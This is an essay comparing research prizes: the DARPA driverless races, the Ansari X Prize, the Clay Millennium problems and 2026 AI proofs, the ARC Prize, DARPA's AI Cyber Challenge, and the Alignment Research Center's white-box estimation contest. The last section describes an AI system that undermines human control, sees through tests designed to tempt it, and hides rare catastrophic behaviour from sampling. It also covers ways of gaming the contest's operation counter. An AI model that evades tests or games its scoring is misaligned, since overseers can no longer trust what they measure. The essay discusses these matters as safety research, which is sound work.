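In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the most successful, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles. No one won the prize. DARPA doubled it and held another race in October 2005. Five vehicles finished that 132-mile course, four of them within the time limit, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 starters got further than any vehicle had in 2004.

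Sensors and computers didn't improve nearly that much in 19 months, so most of the difference probably came from the teams' own work. But distance exaggerates the difference, because a vehicle that can't get past one rock stops there, however well it might have driven the rest of the course. The two courses were also different.

The DARPA races built on a lot of government-funded research. Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, and in 1995 one of them steered itself for most of a trip across the United States. Nobody knows how far the same teams would have got if DARPA had given them the money as grants. The races did bring people together and show outsiders what was possible. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started Google's self-driving car project and hired people from rival teams.

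### The Ansari X Prize

The Ansari prize is the usual example of a prize that draws in private money. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, spent more than $20 million on SpaceShipOne, the spacecraft that won the $10 million prize. Another 25 teams also entered.

Kudymowa and colleagues found claims that large prizes attract between 2 and 50 times their value in private spending. They hadn't checked these figures, and their own guess for the average large prize was 2 to 10 times. These figures don't measure how much extra research prizes cause, because some teams might have spent the money anyway, and teams working separately will have paid to solve the same problems.

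The prize didn't require a new scientific result either. An American government rocket plane, the X-15, had flown above 100 kilometres in 1963. SpaceShipOne's builders showed that a small private company could do it cheaply. They met the sponsor's target on time, but the industry the sponsor wanted took much longer to develop. Virgin Galactic, which licensed the technology in 2004 and hoped to carry passengers within a few years, made its first commercial flight in 2023.

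### The million-dollar mathematics problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Few prizes have had clearer targets, since each problem has an official description and, under the institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), only a complete solution to the problem as described can win.

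The prize money for the seven Millennium Prize Problems seems to have made little difference. Mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, before 2026. Grigori Perelman posted the proof in 2002 and 2003 after seven years of work. The Estonian commentator Port points out in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that he had started well before the prize existed. Perelman refused the million dollars when the institute offered it in 2010. According to Brilliant's *Millennium Prize Problems*, he said that his contribution was no greater than that of Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on.

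A million dollars is also a poor reason to take up a problem like this. A mathematician who thinks that ten years of work has a one in a thousand chance of success can expect to earn $1,000 from the prize. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, carries the same prize as the others, but in May 2026 Scientific American published an article about it titled *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*. Arthur Jaffe, who helped to found the institute, told Harvard Magazine that the money was secondary, because anyone who solved one of the problems would be in mathematics books 500 years later.

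The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* gives aims for the prize besides buying solutions, including recording the hardest problems of the time and making the public more aware of mathematics. The prize may have done well at raising awareness, although the Riemann hypothesis was already famous. David Hilbert had included it in a list of important problems in 1900 without offering any money.

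### The AI proofs of 2026

When the institute announced the prizes, the mathematician Alain Connes said the problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them that its AI had found in 88 hours.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it need not, because the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, then took 17 hours.

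OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. It had started work on September 1, after hearing rumours that two of the Clay problems had been solved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) that the company had heard that models from its rival Anthropic had solved a major problem, and was curious whether its own could too. Port puts the cost of the computing at $10 million or more. OpenAI can't have been after the money, since by that estimate it spent at least ten times the value of a prize it didn't plan to claim.

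The list itself may have had more influence. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Clay problem and only "a few other high-impact problems", so the list probably influenced which problems they tried. This influence would fit the historical studies, in which prizes seemed to work partly by directing attention. But these problems were famous enough that OpenAI might have chosen most of them without the list.

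The exact wording of the target also mattered. The official description allows an outside force, and OpenAI's proof uses one, but mathematicians had also wanted to know for decades what happens without one. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes a 79-page paper on that case, which Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted in November. In their result the fluid still reaches an infinite speed, which would also satisfy the official description.

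On the same day, November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its main library certified both the proof and its statement of the problem in a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

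Money doesn't seem to have been Alpöge's reason either. He had been obsessed with the problem since childhood and told an interviewer after graduating in 2014 that solving it was his dream, according to *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a Wall Street Journal story published in the Hindustan Times. Anthropic declined to comment for the story.

### Who can claim the money

The institute can't yet award either prize. Its rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication, normally a refereed journal, and to be generally accepted by mathematicians after at least two years of scrutiny. The institute then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people to examine it. A proof published at the end of 2026 couldn't win before the end of 2028 unless the institute changed its rules.

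These conditions suited proofs that only people could check. A computer can now check a proof in a day, but a journal's referees still need one they can read. Claude's attempt to write out the Riemann proof in words ran to 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty". The institute can relax its publication requirements if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct, but that exception doesn't cover the two-year wait.

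The rules, which date from 2018, don't mention AI. They allow the institute to pay one person, to divide the money among several solvers or their heirs, or to pay nobody. In a BBC interview quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said of the Riemann prize, "We haven't decided", and noted that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute said on September 11 that the Navier–Stokes problem was "apparently" settled and that it would follow its usual rules in assigning credit.

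There may be other claimants. Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?*, a Polish news report, reports that Alessandro Masullo and Brian Conrad posted an unfinished 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis hours after Alpöge's announcement. They had worked on it for about 12 years and had avoided AI for fear that their ideas would end up in its training data. If the institute rejected Alpöge's proof, they could seek the prize, but only after finishing their own proof and getting it published.

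The institute can also give part of a prize to the author of earlier published work if the solution depends crucially on it. Someone else could therefore still receive the Navier–Stokes money, even though OpenAI has decided not to claim it.

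## Scored contests on AI capabilities

The ARC Prize is useful for studying a contest's counterfactual effect, because its organisers also test commercial AI models on the kind of puzzle that entrants have to solve. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first of these puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system can learn a skill that nobody designed or trained it for, which is also how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the prize in June 2024, and a non-profit foundation now runs it every year on Kaggle.

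### The puzzles

A puzzle starts with a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by some rule, such as filling every closed shape with red or sliding each block until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

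Every puzzle follows a different rule, so remembering old puzzles shouldn't help much. Solving them requires no language, or any knowledge that a young child lacks. When ARC Prize made the second version, ARC-AGI-2, it kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. This shows that people can solve each one, but not that a typical person could solve them all.

### What the rules are for

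Entrants can train their programs on about 1,000 public puzzles and practise on another 120. The organisers keep two equal sets, 240 puzzles in total, hidden. They use the "semi-private" set for the live leaderboard and for testing commercial models. Testing these models means sending puzzles to the companies' computers, where they might leak, so the final ranking uses only the private set, which no company receives.

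Entries run without internet access, so a program can't send the private puzzles out, and entrants can't use models like GPT or Claude, which run on their owners' computers. Entrants have to build a model or download an open one. This lets other people rerun a winning entry years later, even if companies have withdrawn the commercial models of the time.

The contest also limits computing. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that a program in the 2026 contest had 12 hours on four modest graphics chips to solve all 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each. With unlimited computing, a program could test an enormous number of possible rules, and its score would reveal little about how efficiently it learns. The limit also prevents a rich team from buying a better final run, although the team can still spend as much as it likes on training beforehand.

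To be eligible for a prize, entrants must publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. ARC Prize requires them to do this before they learn their private score, so that a team can't find out that it has won and then withhold its method because it thinks the method is worth more than the prize. In 2024 the team MindsAI had the highest score but kept its code secret, so the $25,000 first prize went to the runner-up. ARC Prize (2024) said that at least seven well-funded startups had changed their plans to work on the puzzles, and admitted that the open-source condition didn't suit such companies very well. MindsAI published its code the next year, when it came third.

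In 2025 ARC Prize reserved its largest prize, $700,000, for entries that scored at least 85 percent. It offered only $50,000 for the year's top scores, whatever they were. This let the organisers reward progress every year without paying much for a weak winner.

A panel separately awards prizes for papers, so a promising idea can win even if it scores badly. The best paper of 2025 won $50,000, twice the prize for the highest-scoring entry. Its author, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, trained a network that repeatedly revises its own answer. The network has only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), while even small language models have billions. It solved 45 percent of the puzzles in the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, but only 8 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2.

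### Results from 2024 to 2026

The contest's best scores are hard to compare from year to year because the organisers changed the puzzles after 2024. The right-hand column gives a result from outside the contest, achieved on the semi-private puzzles without the contest's limit on computing power.

| Year | Puzzles | Teams | Best score in the contest | A score from outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
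| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 55.5% | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.0%, at $0.20 a puzzle | 54%, at about $30 a puzzle |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3,543 | 91.25% | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |

In 2024 the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33 percent to 55.5 percent, but nobody won the grand prize. Much of the improvement came from test-time training, in which a program keeps learning while it works on a puzzle. If a puzzle has three example pairs, the program hides one, tries to predict it from the other two, and adjusts its network to reduce the error. It repeats this for each pair and for rotated and recoloured copies, which give it more examples to train on. It then generates several answers to the real question and prefers those it still rates as likely when the puzzle is transformed.

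Teams in an earlier contest, in 2020, had together solved 49 percent of the hidden set of puzzles with programs that searched by brute force through combinations of simple operations. ARC Prize took this as a sign that many of the puzzles revealed little about general intelligence, and replaced them with ARC-AGI-2.

The winning score in 2025 was 24.03 percent. According to NVIDIA, the winners were two of its researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. They generated many artificial puzzles, trained an open language model with 4 billion parameters on them, and added test-time training.

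In 2026 four teams passed 85 percent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that they shared a $150,000 bonus and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 percent. Chen competed for the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit project, and won about $440,000 in all, including prizes from the contest's other tracks. The organisers announced the results on December 4 and are working on a new kind of test.

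### The interactive games

By then the organisers had also added a contest on ARC-AGI-3, which uses simple video games instead of single puzzles. A player gets no instructions and has to find out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, but every leading AI model scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026.

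The score depends on how many moves the program needs compared with a person. The organisers had ten people play each game for the first time and took the second best as the standard. For each level, they divide that person's number of moves by the program's and square the result. A program that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Because of the squaring, a program that tries everything until something works scores poorly. A program gets no extra credit for beating the person.

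ARC Prize awarded money partway through this contest to teams that published their entries. Shared code can make entries more alike, as it did in the TopCoder experiment. ARC Prize (2026) reported that the teams in second and third place in June had both started from its official template and switched to the same open model, Google's Gemma. The leading team, Tufa Labs, let a different open model write and run its own code. Tufa Labs credited its results mainly to better models and to letting the model see images, and found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse.

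Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56 percent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Commercial models improved just as quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model scores of 62.7 percent on the standard test in September and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning between moves. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 percent on the standard test. The contest score isn't directly comparable with these because entrants could write their own supporting software but had to run everything on the contest's computers.

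### What the contest added

Commercial models passed the 85 percent mark on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 before any contest entry did, so no prize was needed to find out whether AI could solve these puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI announced two weeks after the 2024 contest results that its o3 model had scored 87.5 percent, using far more computing than the contest allowed. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, published in The Decoder in July 2026, reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, matching earlier top scores. That contest didn't close until November.

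The contest's entries were cheaper to run. ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best ordinary commercial model scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 a puzzle, and that a system that made Google's Gemini check and revise its answers scored 54 percent at about $30. The contest's top entry scored 24 percent at $0.20 a puzzle, less than a tenth of what the ordinary commercial model cost. A year later, the winning entry matched the commercial models on hardware that a small laboratory could afford.

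Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because the open models that entrants downloaded were getting better. One way to estimate how much is to look at the model Nguyen and Trinh worked with, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. ARC Prize had tested it without a time limit, and it scored 42.4 percent at $0.45 a puzzle. So a general-purpose model that anyone could download was already well ahead of the system NVIDIA's researchers had built specially for the puzzles a year earlier.

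The model was too slow for the contest and first scored 26.8 percent under the time limit. Nguyen and Trinh trained it on examples of its own correct reasoning, then changed how it used its 12 hours. They cut off attempts that ran too long and gave every puzzle one long attempt before giving any a second. They also had the model write a short program after each answer, which they could check against the example pairs. These procedures, rather than the extra training, produced most of the gain. The score rose to 44 percent, in effect matching what the model could do with unlimited time.

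Nguyen and Trinh got further with a larger open model. It had 125 billion parameters, divided into groups called experts, and used only a few experts for each word. They removed the experts that seemed least useful for the puzzles, which freed memory to work on more puzzles at once. With a tool for checking programs, this version scored 56.7 percent.

Chen's winning entry scored about 35 points more than that under the same limits. All the entrants could download the same open models, so I expect much of the gap came from what the teams did with them.

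The comparison is rough, though, because the two scores come from different halves of the hidden set and the teams may have chosen different models.

NVIDIA's Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge, held on Kaggle in 2026, gave everyone the same open model. Entrants could submit only a small set of additional weights for it, so any difference in score had to come from how they had trained those weights. The drawback of such a rule is that nobody can win by finding a better kind of model.

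The open-source condition also made failures public. Nguyen and Trinh built a collection of 12,000 puzzle rules and used it to generate 95,993 artificial puzzles, but training on these was no better than training on 1,920 real ones. A company would have had little reason to publish this result, which could save another team weeks of work.

Published code also lets outsiders combine methods. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a solver with no neural network. It solved 13.3 percent of the public test puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 winner's published program, it scored 31.5 percent on the Kaggle leaderboard. That may not be much of an improvement, since Nguyen and Trinh found that the 2025 program averaged 29 percent by itself and that repeated runs of the same program typically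 differed by about two points.

The prize has attracted attention. Entrants submitted 47 papers in 2024, 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026, and by the end of 2025 four leading AI companies were reporting their models' scores on the puzzles. It's harder to tell whether the prize changed what the companies built, because they had strong commercial reasons to improve their models' reasoning and the prize is tiny compared with their budgets.

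### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from August 2023 to August 2025 to produce tools that people could use directly. Teams built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on such software, and volunteers maintain much of it.

The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what there was to find. A system could prove it had found a flaw by producing an input that triggered it. The organisers could test a repair by running the same input again and checking that the program still worked normally. Planting the flaws made the problem well defined, as planting a secret trigger in a language model does.

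DARPA mixed push and pull funding, so the teams didn't have to cover all their own costs. It gave seven small companies $1 million each before the semi-final, and the seven finalists $2 million each afterwards. The final prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, so less than a third of the $29.5 million total depended on the final result. AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also contributed access to their models.

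In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws (86 percent, according to DARPA) and repaired 43 (68 percent). In the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. Language models also improved a lot during that year, so the teams' work doesn't explain all of the gain. Each task cost about $152 on average.

They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied repairs for 11. If those 18 were the only benefit, DARPA would have paid more than $1.6 million for each, so the value of the contest depends mostly on whether people keep using the tools. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and set aside another $1.4 million for teams that got the systems working on important software. But the teams had built them for the contest's cloud computers, which made them awkward for others to run. Members of Team Atlanta, which won the contest, later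 developed a framework called OSS-CRS to get around this problem and used it to find new bugs in other open-source projects.

The ARC Prize has no equivalent follow-up cost, because solutions to its coloured-grid puzzles have no practical use. Its useful product is the methods, which other researchers can learn from a paper. A sponsor who wants a working tool should expect to pay for maintenance after the contest ends.

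### Whether such contests speed up the wrong thing

A contest that makes AI more capable may be bad for safety, because researchers don't yet know how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and faster progress towards those systems leaves less time to find out. The ARC Prize is clearly open to this objection, since its rules list "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among its goals.

The organisers' main defence is openness. In an earlier copy of its rules, ARC Prize says its ultimate goal is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that this is why entrants should share their work. Sharing addresses the worry that a few companies will control AGI, but not the worry that AGI will arrive too soon. It could even bring AGI sooner, because every company can adopt a published method. Nobody can withdraw a published method if it turns out to be dangerous, although openness has some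 benefit for safety because safety researchers can study the method too.

The organisers also argued in 2024 that AGI was further off than many people feared. In their results post, they wrote that progress had stalled before the prize began, and that the debate over SB-1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from AI, rested on a mistaken belief that companies could reach AGI just by making language models bigger. They agreed with the governor's veto of the bill because they thought AGI still needed new ideas. But the prize was meant to encourage such ideas, so its success would remove their reason for not worrying. Commercial models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 have also since risen from below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, with their makers' own software, in about six months.

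A better defence is that the prize probably hasn't sped up progress towards AGI much. Companies passed 85 percent on both sets of puzzles before any entrant did, and they would presumably have kept improving their models without the prize. But the organisers weaken this defence when they credit the prize with redirecting startups and helping to restart progress. Its clearest contribution is making an existing ability cheaper and more widely available, which affects who can use that ability more than how soon AGI arrives.

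The objection applies less to the AI Cyber Challenge, because the ability it tested was meant to make software safer. DARPA gave more points for repairing a flaw than for finding one. But the finalists' tools are now public, and attackers can use them just to find flaws.

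## A scored contest on a safety problem: estimating a network's output from its weights

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a scored contest in AI safety research. Entrants had to predict a neural network's average output from its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The contest was called "white-box" because entrants could look inside the network. Paul Christiano, who had funded the first AI Alignment Prize, helped organise it, and the contest platform AIcrowd handled the entries. Judges, rather than a scoring system, had assessed entries for the Center's 2022 prize, which sought proposals on how to get a model to report information it has learned.

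### Why running a model may not be enough

The Alignment Research Center would eventually like to know whether there are unusual situations in which an AI system would undermine human control. In its announcement of the contest, the Center argues that running the system on many inputs, the obvious way to find out, may not work because a highly intelligent system may not fall for a test designed to tempt it.

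Sampling can also miss rare behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a system whose output is catastrophic only if three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, happen at once. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in a billion billion, and estimating it from random inputs would take about a billion billion runs. Someone who knew from the system's structure that all three events were required, and that they were independent, could estimate each probability separately with about 3 million runs in total and multiply the results.

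Real networks are much messier than this, but the Center conjectures that something similar is possible for all of them. Its "matching sampling principle" holds that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. People wouldn't need to understand the explanation, as long as the algorithm could use it.

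The Center calls an algorithm "mechanistic" if it deduces its estimate from the network's structure, though the Center has no formal definition of the term. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampling method would estimate that the network's average output is about 1. A mechanistic method would take those hundred outputs as given but wouldn't extend the pattern to other inputs until it had found a reason for it.

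Such estimates might also change how developers train models. Ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid a disaster so rare that it never comes up, but training on an estimate computed from the weights might.

### Why the Center began with random networks

The Center compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which one proves the first case and then shows how to get from each case to the next. The first case is an untrained network, whose weights are random numbers. The next step would be to update the estimate each time training adjusts the weights.

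The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports progress on the first case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the Center's methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Their advantage grows as the layers get wider, but they do worse as the network gets deeper. The Center was confident that someone could improve the methods a lot, and launched the contest to test this.

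Random networks also suit a contest because the organisers can generate as many new ones as they need for hidden test cases, and can find the right answers by running each network an enormous number of times. With trained networks, the organisers would have to choose a particular training method, and entrants could then use a lot of their own computing to fit a formula to the networks that method tends to produce. Such a formula might win the contest without teaching anyone how to analyse a network.

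### The task

The networks in the contest's first prize round had 32 layers of 256 neurons. Each neuron multiplied the 256 numbers it received by its own weights, added up the results, and passed on the sum if positive or zero otherwise. The inputs were 256 random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.

Each entrant's program received the weights and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The organisers compared these estimates with averages from their own sampling, which used about 15,000 times as much computing as the program could use.

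The exact answer for the first layer can be calculated without running the network. If a neuron has two inputs, with weights 3 and 4, its weighted sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Replacing the negative values with zero gives an average of 5 / √(2π), or about 2.

The second layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a bell curve and tend to rise and fall together. The Center's method, cumulant propagation, handles this by passing a summary of the numbers from layer to layer. The simplest version tracks only averages. Better versions also track how pairs of neurons vary together, and then third cumulants, which capture how lopsided the distribution is. Each summary leaves out some information, so errors build up with depth.

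### The score

For each network, the grader took the difference between the estimated and reference output of each last-layer neuron, squared it, and averaged the squares over the neurons. This is the mean squared error. The grader then multiplied it by a factor for the amount of computing used:

score = error × max(0.1, C / B)

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations the program used and B is the most it was allowed. The final score was the average over all the test networks, and lower was better. If a program used more than B operations on a network, the grader replaced its estimates with zeros. The floor kept an inaccurate program from winning just by using very few operations. AIcrowd first set the floor at 0.5 and later lowered it to 0.1.

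Counting operations instead of time meant that a faster computer gave no advantage. It also had an odd effect on sampling. Suppose a program runs the network on n random inputs and averages the outputs. If the variance of the outputs is V, the expected squared error of the average is V / n. If each run costs c operations, the total cost is cn. As long as the program stays within the budget and above the floor,

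score = (V / n) × (cn / B) = Vc / B

The number of samples cancels out, so running the network more often reduces the error but doesn't improve the score.

A participant called qi_zhang5 measured V at about 0.0405 for these networks, according to jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods. Each run takes about 4.2 million operations, because the network has 32 layers of 65,536 weights and each weight needs a multiplication and an addition. The budget was 272 billion operations. With errors and scores in billionths, the formula gives:

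| Inputs sampled | Share of budget used | Expected error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,850 | 100% | 624 | 624 |
| 32,425 | 50% | 1,249 | 624 |
| 6,485 | 10% | 6,245 | 624 |
| 3,242 | 5% | 12,490 | 1,249 |

The last row is worse because the factor can't go below 0.1. Plain sampling scored 647 billionths, within 4 percent of the prediction. Another participant, violeta, checked the formula's main assumption by running a slightly improved sampler with between 4,096 and 32,768 inputs. The error was almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of inputs.

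An entrant who wanted to beat 647 therefore had to choose inputs that gave a more accurate average, use less compute per run, or stop sampling. The Center mainly wanted entrants to stop sampling, but the scoring gave equal credit for all three.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, describes an entry that did the first two. It replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048, spread so evenly that they give exactly the right average for a whole class of simple functions. This used 99 percent of the budget. The entry then used a known shortcut for multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits each table into blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applied five times over, it reduces 32,768 multiplications to 16,807. The program now used 64 percent of the budget, its error was the same as before, and its score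 improved by a factor of 1.54.

That was a fair way to win points, and skye_nygaard suggested that the Center look at it. But the shortcut speeds up any program that multiplies large tables, so the improvement revealed nothing new about what networks do.

### Three rounds with different networks

The organisers changed the networks twice:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries closed (2026) | June | August | 17 October |
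| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network (operations) | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes for the best scores | none | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best idea | none | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The best warm-up entries seem to have been variants of the Center's own method. For Phase 1, the organisers made the networks four times as deep, and AIcrowd promised "more structure to recover" in *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The Center's method was weakest on deep networks, so entrants had plenty of room to improve it.

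Most of the leading entrants went back to sampling. One team found that the advantage of the Center's third-cumulant method shrank from 46-fold in networks with 4 layers to 1.3-fold in networks with 32. Programs that tracked only averages and pairs could not improve on scores of around 900 billionths, which is worse than plain sampling. The fixed set of inputs scored 155. A team called Puffi reached 91 by sampling with a similar set and then correcting the result with an analysis of the weights, which reduced the error by about 18 percent.

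Another participant, trim_qewas, estimated how far the simpler analysis could go by giving a program the true averages and pairwise relationships at every layer. Even with this information, which a real entry wouldn't have, the program scored 55 billionths, worse than the public leaderboard leader's 18. This showed the Center that perfecting the simpler method wouldn't have been enough.

At a town hall in July, the Center's researchers said they still expected cumulant methods to beat carefully chosen samples in the long run, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) says that variations of sampling had tended to do best, and that the new shape should make cumulant methods more competitive.

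A participant called 504aldo, who was around tenth in September, reported in *Everything we tried* that plain sampling scored about 1,200 billionths on the new networks, while their own analysis of the weights scored 5.4 (lower is better). The leader at the time scored about 2.7. The comparison partly understates what sampling can do, since the best published samplers in Phase 1 had scored about seven times better than plain sampling. But an improvement of that size would still leave sampling about 30 times worse than 504aldo's program.

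Most of this reversal probably came from the shape of the networks. jamesrahenry had compared a basic analysis of the weights with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths. Sampling overtook analysis before 24 layers in networks 64 neurons wide, but not until at least 48 layers in networks 1,024 neurons wide. The Phase 1 networks were close to the point where the two methods perform equally well, and the Phase 2 networks, with only 16 layers, were well within the range where analysis performs better.

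The organisers had therefore chosen a problem that favoured the method they wanted people to work on. This is reasonable for a research sponsor that wants to improve a particular method, and Phase 2 could still show how much entrants could improve it, but not whether it is better in general. At this size, the Center's published third-cumulant method would have used 3.7 times the budget and so been scored as if it had predicted zeros. 504aldo reduced the computation to a quarter of the budget, partly with the same multiplication shortcut, and halved the error by including some information about fourth cumulants in a way that took little extra computation.

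### Counting the computation

The score's reliability depended on flopscope, the program that counted operations. The Center warned at the start that an entry could cheat flopscope, for instance by changing the counts held in memory, and that entrants were responsible for making sure theirs didn't, even if an AI had written the code.

Some of its flaws benefited people who weren't trying to cheat. A participant called mliston found that one function counted multiplications but not additions toward the compute limit, which let a program do roughly twice as much sampling. They told the organisers and didn't put forward their best-scoring entry, which had used the function.

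In Phase 1, entrants could also do calculations outside flopscope. The grader converted the time these took into operations, at 100 billion per second, and included time spent on ordinary bookkeeping. One entrant's program spent less than half a percent of its running time on work outside flopscope, but that work made up 12 percent of the computation counted toward its total. skye_nygaard rejected a change that saved 524 million counted operations because it added 2.2 seconds of other work, which the grader would have converted to about 220 billion operations. Entrants were therefore spending effort on details unrelated to neural networks.

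Phase 2 banned all calculation outside flopscope. Programs could still use ordinary Python for up to 0.4 seconds per network to decide which operations to run next. AIcrowd also cut each team's daily limit from 50 entries to 10. Automatic checks ran on every entry, and a person reviewed anything that the checks and an AI agent couldn't resolve.

The repairs caused problems for people who had already entered. The rules for counting compute changed three times in three weeks near the end of Phase 1, according to *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier*, and scores under different versions weren't comparable. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* reports that one unchanged entry went from 997 to 1,768 billionths when flopscope began to count high-precision arithmetic double. The organisers rescored old entries to keep the ranking consistent, but a design chosen under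 the old rules could now be the wrong one.

Participants kept reporting pricing errors in Phase 2. AIcrowd said it would fix some of them and rescore the affected entries before teams chose which to put forward for the prizes.

### Entries tuned to the public networks

The grader ran each Phase 1 entry on 50 networks whose results counted on the public leaderboard and 50 whose results stayed private. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. This pattern was very unlikely to happen by chance, and marius_binner asked whether the rules allowed entrants to tune their programs to the public networks.

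The organisers replied that neither set would decide the prizes. Each team could put forward two entries, which the organisers would run on new random networks. They would generate enough networks to separate teams with similar scores.

By August two entries had public scores of 0.1 and 1.5 billionths, far better than any published method could explain. jamesrahenry found that both had disappeared after AIcrowd's last public rescoring, and that one of their authors now had an ordinary entry in 32nd place. Nobody had publicly explained how the two entries worked.

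Public rank was a poor guide to progress for honest entrants too. In *Public #16 → #40 despite a better score*, konstantin_baltsat describes an entry that fell 24 places while its score improved slightly, because other entries improved more.

### AI systems as entrants

The Center encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked. It held the contest partly to see whether AI could make progress on the Center's research problems once they had been turned into a score to improve. It wasn't sure it would learn anything general from programs written mostly by AI, but thought the experiment was worth trying.

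Many entrants took up the offer. 504aldo said that Anthropic's Claude had written every line of their code, while they had chosen the directions, run the experiments and decided what to submit. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. skye_nygaard warned that their explanation of how their program worked was an interpretation of code they hadn't written line by line.

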